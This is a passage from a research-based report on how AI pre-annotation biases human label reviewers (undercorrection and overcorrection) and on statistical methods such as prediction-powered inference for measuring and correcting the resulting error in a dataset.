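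Gao and colleagues did not compare their design with ordinary pre-annotation, so its effect on label quality is unknown. A language model had helped identify patterns for the annotation guidelines, although experts reviewed them. Annotators could therefore have picked up some of a model's interpretations from the guidelines without seeing its labels.

### Explanations

An explanation might help reviewers spot a bad label, or it might make the label more persuasive. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled classification experiments from 27 articles, with 7,706 participants. Participants who saw explanations along with an AI's suggestions did better than those who saw only the suggestions, but by just 0.09 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). If people's accuracy had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points,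 this would be about 1.4 points.

Even that average may be too high, because the effect was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias and 0.05 in those with a low risk. Without the high-risk studies, the average fell to 0.07 and could have been due to chance. Haag found no significant difference between explanations that listed influential features, showed similar examples or described what would have changed the AI's answer.

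The analysis measured only accuracy, so u and o could have moved in opposite directions. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, recorded both kinds of change. They asked 200 people to judge whether cars cost more than $15,000, showed them an AI's answer and let them revise their own. The AI was wrong half the time. Half the participants also saw how much each feature of a car had influenced the AI's answer.

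People who found the AI more transparent switched to its answers more often, whether it was right or wrong. Those who trusted its competence more or held it more responsible for the result also made more harmful switches. But participants reported these attitudes in a questionnaire after the task, so some other difference between them could explain the links. The explanations themselves correlated only weakly with harmful switches (0.11) and helpful ones (0.04), and neither correlation is distinguishable from chance in a sample of this size.

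The maze experiments suggest that an explanation helps when it makes checking easier. This could be why quotations from web pages helped the newer raters in Jain and colleagues' study more than the AI's full reasoning did. A rater can use a quotation to argue against the AI's verdict, whereas the AI's reasoning supports that verdict. For the bus post, an interface could show the rule about quoted abuse next to the full text, without highlighting the insult that led to the label.

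### Colours that show where a model is unsure

When a reviewer has many boxes to check in image annotation, a cue can help her decide where to start. In *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention*, Kassem Sbeyti, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 120 people correct the boxes a model had drawn around objects in driving scenes. Half of them saw borders colored by the model's uncertainty about a box's position, from blue for low to red for high.

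| | Average fit with the correct boxes | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 86.9% | – |
| Review without colours | 88.3% | 26.7 seconds |
| Review with colours | 89.0% | 24.8 seconds |

The improvements are small, and the evidence is weaker for greater speed than for better boxes. The quality gain also became uncertain when the researchers accounted for the initial quality of the model's boxes, although it remained on the harder images.

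With the colours, people were more likely to edit boxes the model was unsure about than those it was sure about, the reverse of what they did without them. This probably prevented some needless changes to good boxes, but people also left more of the blue boxes unedited, including any that were badly placed. The average fit does not show how many badly placed blue boxes they missed.

Whether such a cue lowers u depends on what share of the errors it marks. Suppose a reviewer catches 60% of badly placed boxes without a cue. With one, she catches 85% of the bad boxes it marks as uncertain and 20% of the other bad boxes. She will catch more bad boxes overall only if the cue marks at least 62% of them. If it marks half, her overall catch rate falls to about 53%, even though she catches more of the marked ones than she would without the cue.

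Confidence scores had a worse effect in the fact-checking experiments. This may be because a score next to a single verdict gives a rater a reason to believe it, while colours on a crowded image help her choose what to check. No experiment described here has tested that explanation.

### AI critics and debates

An AI critic looks for mistakes in another model's output and describes them to a human rater. A well-known early example is CriticGPT, from McAleese and colleagues' *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). According to Jain and colleagues, CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. They also mention a trade-off between how many problems a critic finds and how many it invents.

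That trade-off affects both error rates. Suppose a model mislabels 100 of 1,000 posts. A reviewer changes a label only when a critic objects to it, and she accepts 75% of valid objections and 30% of false ones.

| | Cautious critic | Thorough critic |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels it objects to | 80 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
| Right labels it objects to | 90 of 900 | 225 of 900 |
| Wrong labels that remain | 40 | about 29 |
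| Right labels she changes | 27 | about 68 |
| **Total errors** | **67** | **about 96** |

The thorough critic lowers u further, but its false objections cancel nearly all the benefit of review.

Researchers have also tried debates, in which AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides. Jain and colleagues report that debates have helped when the AI had information that the person lacked, but have made little difference otherwise. In their own test, raters who saw opposing arguments were right on 64.9% of the doubtful sentences, compared with 67.3% for unaided raters, but this difference could be due to chance. The researchers had not trained their model to argue both sides, and the length of the arguments may have discouraged raters from reading them, so a better debate might improve accuracy more.

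### Training, accountability and pay

The improvement among Google DeepMind's raters suggests that practice can matter more than the display. Their accuracy on all sentences rose by 7.6 points between the first and last experiments, a larger gain than any form of help produced on the doubtful sentences. Training could also cover how the model performs. Jain and colleagues cite research in which people and AI were more likely to work well together if people had learned about the strengths and weaknesses of each. A lesson about the classifier's weaknesses should include examples it labels correctly, or reviewers may start to override every post of a certain kind, as in the earlier example about sarcasm.

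The effect of accountability probably depends on which decisions reviewers have to justify. If they must give a reason for every change, they will tend to make fewer changes, both good and bad, as people did in the emissions study when they had to type a correction. If they must give a reason for every acceptance, they should make more of both. Matschak and colleagues suggest reminding people that the final decision is theirs and asking them to justify a switch to the AI's answer, but tested neither idea. A team could instead ask for reasons on a random sample of all decisions, which would make neither choice easier than the other.

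Bonuses have had little effect. In one of the fact-checking experiments, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their answers right. Unaided accuracy on the doubtful sentences was 68.9% with the bonus and 67.3% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Raters offered the bonus took longer and still relied too much on the AI when they saw its reasoning and verdict. The bonus in the emissions study made no meaningful difference either, although Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which larger rewards did reduce over-reliance.

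Fewer review designs address algorithm aversion than automation bias. Letting people adjust a forecast made them more willing to use it, but a reviewer cannot make a small adjustment to a class label.

### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. Those people must be able to disregard or reverse a system's output and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, which the article calls automation bias. The article covers uses such as hiring and credit scoring, so it would not normally apply to a social media company's label queue.

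These duties were due to apply from August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law has moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

Article 14 mentions automation bias but not algorithm aversion. A provider could respond with a warning about over-reliance, but warnings did not stop the fact-checkers from following wrong AI verdicts. Jain and colleagues argue that effective oversight requires people and AI to do better together than either does alone, but Article 14 does not require this.

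### How the designs compare

None of these experiments clearly showed a design lowering both error rates compared with ordinary pre-annotation of every item. Blind labeling with expert review of disagreements has the best chance of doing so, but takes the most time. For projects without that time, the evidence best supports accepting the model's confident labels without review, apart from audits, and showing reviewers evidence but no suggested label for the rest. The table compares each design with ordinary pre-annotation.

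| Design | Effect on u | Effect on o | Cost in time | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending only low-confidence labels to people | Rises, because confident mistakes go unreviewed | Falls, because nobody changes confident labels | Large saving | Moderate: accuracy gains in repeated experiments on one task |
| Evidence without a verdict | Falls | Rises | Slower than unaided checking | Moderate for new raters; no overall benefit for practised ones |
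| Answering first, waiting or clicking to see the label | Falls | Probably rises | An extra step or a delay | Moderate: a clear fall in u in one experiment, but a later failure |
| Blind labels, with an expert settling disagreements | Should fall | Should fall | Highest | Weak: in use, but without a comparison |
| Explanations | Unclear; may rise | Unclear | More to read | Strong that the average gain in accuracy is small; weak on u and o |
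| Colours that mark uncertain boxes | Falls on marked boxes; may rise on others | Probably falls | Slight saving | Moderate: one experiment with small gains |
| AI critics | Should fall | Rises if the critic invents problems | Time to read and check objections | Weak for label review |
| Training and practice | Should fall | Should fall | Time before the benefit appears | Weak: accuracy rose with practice, but without a control group |
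| Having to justify decisions | Depends on which decisions need a reason | Depends on which decisions need a reason | Time to write reasons | Weak |
| Accuracy bonuses | Little change | Little change | Slower in the fact-checking study | Moderate: little benefit in two studies |

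## How can a team measure and correct the distortion in its own labels?

Labelling software usually records how often reviewers change a model label, how often they agree with each other and how long they spend on each item. None of these figures shows whether the final labels are right. The override rate, for instance, mixes good changes with bad ones:

override rate = e × (1 − u) + (1 − e) × o

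Suppose a classifier is wrong on 10% of posts. Two teams can then have the same override rate and very different datasets.

| | Team 1 | Team 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Undercorrection rate (u) | 20% | 80% |
| Overcorrection rate (o) | 2% | 8.7% |
| Override rate | 9.8% | 9.8% |
| Labels wrong after review | 3.8% | 15.8% |

Agreement between annotators is also an unreliable check, because they can all make the same mistake. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) divides labelling error into parts that come from the item, from the annotator's lasting tendencies and from passing circumstances such as tiredness. An item that misleads everyone produces agreement on a wrong label, just as a shared model suggestion can. Time per item is not a reliable check either, because a quick confirmation may mean that the post was easy or that the reviewer didn't read it. In the emissions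 experiment, people spent about as long on wrong figures as on right ones.

A team can get the missing information from three measurements.

| Measurement | What it estimates |
|---|---|
| Planted items with known answers | u and o |
| Hiding the model label on random items | How far the label pulls reviewers |
| Blind expert labels on a random sample | The error that remains in the dataset |

### Planted items

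The team adds posts to the queue whose correct labels it already knows, some with a correct model label and some with a wrong one. It then estimates u and o from reviewers' decisions on these posts. The added posts are most useful for estimating u, because wrong model labels are scarce in ordinary work. If the classifier is wrong on 5% of posts, a random sample of 400 contains only about 20 wrong labels.

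The planted errors should be mistakes the classifier really made. Invented errors may be too easy to spot, as altered digits were in the emissions experiment, which would make u look too low. Planted errors should also be rare. If the classifier is wrong on 2% of posts and the team plants a wrong label on every twentieth post, reviewers see more than three times as many errors as usual and may become more careful.

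The known answers must also come from an independent source. In another study from his dissertation, Beck combined language-model labels with checks by non-experts to build a gold standard of company emissions figures, which greatly reduced the need for specialists. A team that used its own classifier in this way could not plant the mistakes it most needs to know about, which are the ones its checkers had missed.

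Small samples leave a lot of uncertainty. The table shows 95% Wilson confidence intervals and the ranges they produce for 10,000 posts, 1,000 of which the classifier mislabels.

| Planted items | Estimate | 95% interval | Wrong labels implied in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 wrong labels, 8 accepted | u = 40% | 22–61% | 220–610 |
| 200 wrong labels, 80 accepted | u = 40% | 33–47% | 330–470 |
| 100 right labels, 5 changed | o = 5% | 2–11% | 190–1,010 |

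With 20 planted errors, the team can't tell whether its reviewers catch most of the classifier's mistakes or miss most of them. The interval for o is narrower but corresponds to more posts, because the classifier gets nine labels right for every one it gets wrong.

Showing the same 20 posts to ten reviewers yields 200 answers, but they are less informative than answers about 200 different posts. One confusing post can dominate the result, as the BlackBerry table did in the emissions experiment.

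### Hiding the model label at random

The software can hide the classifier's label on a random 5% of posts and give the reviewer a blank form. Suppose reviewers agree with the classifier on 94% of the 9,500 posts where they see its label and on 82% of the 500 where they don't. Showing the label then raises agreement by 12 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 9 to 15.

The software has to hide the AI's labels on randomly chosen posts throughout the project. If the team hid labels only in the first week, it would confuse the effect of seeing them with the effects of practice or fatigue. In one of Beck's studies, annotators became slightly less likely to call a statement hateful or offensive as they worked through a task.

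A pull of 12 points could come from reviewers copying mistakes or from reviewers noticing things they would have missed. The comparison can't distinguish the two, but a team can do so with expert labels. Suppose that, on posts the classifier gets wrong, reviewers record its wrong answer 40% of the time when they see it and 25% when they don't. The undercorrection rate u is 40%, but the display accounts for only 15 points of it. Reviewers would have made the other errors anyway, so clearer guidelines might help more than a different display.

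Randomly hiding the classifier's labels may also understate its influence, because reviewers who have learned to make the same mistakes may repeat them when the labels are hidden. The team could give some of the posts to people who have never worked with the classifier.

### Correcting a dataset-level estimate

For the audit, experts label a random sample without seeing the model label or the reviewed label. The sample should come from the whole dataset, including any posts that skipped review.

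Suppose a team has 10,000 reviewed labels, of which 18% are positive ("hate speech"). In a random sample of 500, 17% of the reviewed labels are positive, compared with 11% of the blind expert labels. The experts disagree with 35 of the positive labels (7% of the sample) and 5 of the negative labels (1%). If the experts are right, 8% of the reviewed labels in the sample are wrong.

To correct the share of positives, the team adds the average difference between expert and reviewed labels in the sample to the average of all the reviewed labels:

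corrected share = 18% + (11% − 17%) = 12%

The answer isn't simply the experts' 11%, because the sample happened to contain slightly fewer reviewed positives than the full dataset.

This is the simplest case of prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed for combining many machine predictions with a few trusted measurements. They note that survey statisticians already knew the formula for an average as the "difference estimator". Its standard error has two parts:

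standard error = √(variance of the differences ÷ sample size + variance of the reviewed labels ÷ number of reviewed labels)

For yes-or-no labels, the variance of the differences is the share of labels that the experts changed minus the square of the net change, an expression that also appears in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026). Here it is 0.08 − 0.06² = 0.0764. The variance of the reviewed labels is 0.18 × 0.82 = 0.1476. The standard error is therefore:

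√(0.0764 ÷ 500 + 0.1476 ÷ 10,000) ≈ 0.013

Multiplying the unrounded figure by 1.96 gives a margin of 2.5 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 9.5% to 14.5%.

| Method | Estimated share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed labels alone | 18% | 17.2–18.8% |
| Expert labels alone | 11% | 8.3–13.7% |
| Corrected | 12% | 9.5–14.5% |
| Corrected, with tuning | 11.5% | 9.5–13.6% |

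The uncorrected labels give the narrowest interval, but it is centred on the wrong value. The basic correction is only slightly more precise than the experts' labels alone, which would need a sample of about 585 to match its precision.

When experts label only a small part of the data, the basic correction beats using expert labels alone if the variance of the cheap labels is less than twice their covariance with the expert labels (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026, *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*). In the example, the variance is 0.141 and twice the covariance is 0.163, so the condition barely holds.

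The last row of the table uses a weight, λ, to reduce the influence of imperfect labels:

tuned share = λ × average of all reviewed labels + average of (expert label − λ × reviewed label) in the sample

A λ of 1 applies the basic correction, and a λ of 0 uses only the experts' labels. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ. The best value here is about 0.55, which makes the estimate as precise as one from about 920 expert labels alone.

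The team has to estimate λ from the audit, and a small audit may give a poor value. Mani, Xu and colleagues show in *No Free Lunch* (2025) that tuning can then do worse than using the expert labels alone. For normally distributed data, tuning helps only if the correlation between cheap and expert labels is above 1 ÷ √(n − 2), where n is the number of expert labels. That threshold is 0.24 with 20 expert labels and 0.04 with 500. Yes-or-no labels aren't normally distributed, but the correlation of 0.69 in the example is far above both thresholds.

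### Comparing groups and choosing the sample

A team may want to know more than an overall share, such as whether new accounts post more hate speech than old ones. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) presents design-based supervised learning, a method for such analyses. In one of its simulations, cheap labels were 90% accurate, yet the 95% confidence intervals from an uncorrected regression contained the true value only 40% of the time. Even a small error rate can make intervals miss this often if errors are more common in one group than another.

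Their method gives each item an adjusted value:

adjusted value = predicted label + (expert label − predicted label) ÷ chance of an expert label

The second part applies only to items in the audit. The predictions normally come from models trained to predict the expert label, and each item's prediction comes from a model trained without that item. In a simple case, the reviewed label can serve as the prediction. Every post in the example had a 5% chance of entering the audit, so each expert correction counts 20 times. The corrections remove a net 30 positives from the sample, which lowers the estimate for the dataset by 30 × 20 = 600, from 1,800 positives to 1,200, or 12%.

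Some posts can have a higher chance of getting an expert label than others, so a team could audit 10% of flagged posts and 2% of the rest. But the team has to know each post's chance, and none can be zero. An audit of only appealed posts would not qualify, because all other posts would have no chance of being selected.

Egami and colleagues also estimated class shares from a language model's labels and 100 expert labels. On a misinformation task, the model was 78% accurate, and its labels alone gave shares that were off by 9 percentage points. The correction removed this bias, and its typical error was 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the expert labels alone. On a toxicity task, where the model was only 57% accurate, the typical errors were 4.9 points with the correction and 5.0 with the expert labels alone. The correction remains valid when the model's labels are poor, but those labels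 save little expert work. The model's labels in these tests were unreviewed, so the savings with reviewed labels could differ.

Song and colleagues list three assumptions behind the original prediction-powered method. In a labelling project, they amount to these:

- The audited items are a random sample of the dataset.
- The cheap labels don't depend on the experts' answers. If the team trains its classifier on the audit and then uses the same audit for the correction, the classifier's errors look too small and the interval is too narrow.
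- Every item has the information needed to produce a cheap label.

### When the experts are wrong

Both methods treat the expert label as correct. Suppose the true share of hate speech is 12%, but the experts see the reviewed labels and accept 40% of the mistakes they would otherwise have fixed. They now make 21 changes from positive to negative and 3 the other way. The corrected share becomes 14.4%, with an interval of about 12.4% to 16.4%. Anchoring has made the estimate less accurate and the interval narrower, because the experts changed fewer labels.

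Experts can be wrong even when they don't see the labels, and many audits rely on ordinary annotators. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, studied audits in which two people label every sampled item and an expert settles the label for only some of the items. They simulated datasets of 50,000 items and audited 10% of each. When they treated the two people's majority label as correct, the 95% confidence intervals for the share of positives contained the true share in 82% of runs in the easiest scenario and 43% in the hardest.

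Their solution first uses the items that the expert settled to correct the audit labels, then uses the corrected audit to correct the dataset. The intervals then contained the true share in 94–95% of runs. But the method depends on the expert's accuracy. In another simulation, the expert was wrong on 5% of items, more often in one part of the data than another, and the intervals for a regression effect contained the true value in only 78% of runs.

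Chew and Williams recommend sending items to the expert more often when the annotators disagree, but also sending some on which they agree, since the annotators can make the same mistake.

Sometimes even a good expert can't supply the right label. *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (2026) notes that a text may lack information that the definition requires. If the guidelines define a threat by the writer's intention, an expert may be unable to say whether "People like you don't last long in this town" is a threat. A larger audit would not solve this, but a definition based on the text's wording might.

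### Single labels and test scores

These corrections apply to totals, averages and comparisons, but they don't repair individual labels. If a reviewer marked a post positive and the expert marked it negative, the post's adjusted value in the example is 1 − 20 = −19, which makes sense only as part of a sum. The 9,500 posts outside the audit keep their reviewed labels, and about 8% of those labels are probably wrong. A classifier trained on those labels would still learn from the errors.

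A test set is easier to repair, at least for comparing two models. In the earlier example, reviewers' mistakes made Model A appear better than Model B. To correct the ranking, experts would need to provide blind labels for only the 120 posts, out of 1,000, on which the models disagreed. The team would still need a random audit to estimate either model's accuracy.

### What the documentation should record

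Someone who downloads a finished dataset can't tell from the labels whether people wrote them or only approved an AI's suggestions. So the documentation should describe how the labels were reviewed. For the 10,000 posts above, the record might look like this.

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Model | Name, version, settings and dates of use |
| What reviewers saw | The full post with the model label already selected, and no confidence score |
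| Which items they reviewed | All 10,000 |
| How often they changed labels | 250 of 1,950 "hate speech" labels (13%) and 100 of 8,050 "not hate speech" labels (1%) |
| Blind audit | A random 500; experts saw neither label and changed 35 to negative and 5 to positive |
| Test labels | Made on a blank form by people who had not reviewed this classifier's output |

Describing the screen matters because small differences in it can change the labels. In an experiment in Beck's dissertation, annotators labelled hate speech differently when two questions appeared on separate screens rather than together. The team should list overrides by class, since an overall override rate of 3.5% would hide how much more often these reviewers rejected "hate speech" than "not hate speech".

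Gao and colleagues give a useful example in their paper on the Duolingo dataset. They describe the blind labelling and explain that the team chose about twice as many sentences on which the model and the old labels disagreed as sentences on which they agreed. A third of the chosen sentences were labelled "adult", and a reader who didn't know how they were chosen might take that as the normal rate in Duolingo's material.

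Readers need the entry on test labels to judge whether they can trust a model's score. Schroeder and colleagues warn that scoring a model against labels it has influenced is bad practice, but likely to become more common as teams add human approval to automated labelling. If annotators saw a model's suggestions when they labelled the test set, the documentation should name that model so that readers know which scores may be too high.

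The team should also keep the model label, the reviewed label and any blind expert label in separate columns, along with each item's chance of entering the audit. Chew and Williams's method needs those chances, which may be impossible to reconstruct later. The model's probability for each class is worth storing too, because *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) finds that using the full set of probabilities, rather than only the top label, can affect a corrected estimate's precision.
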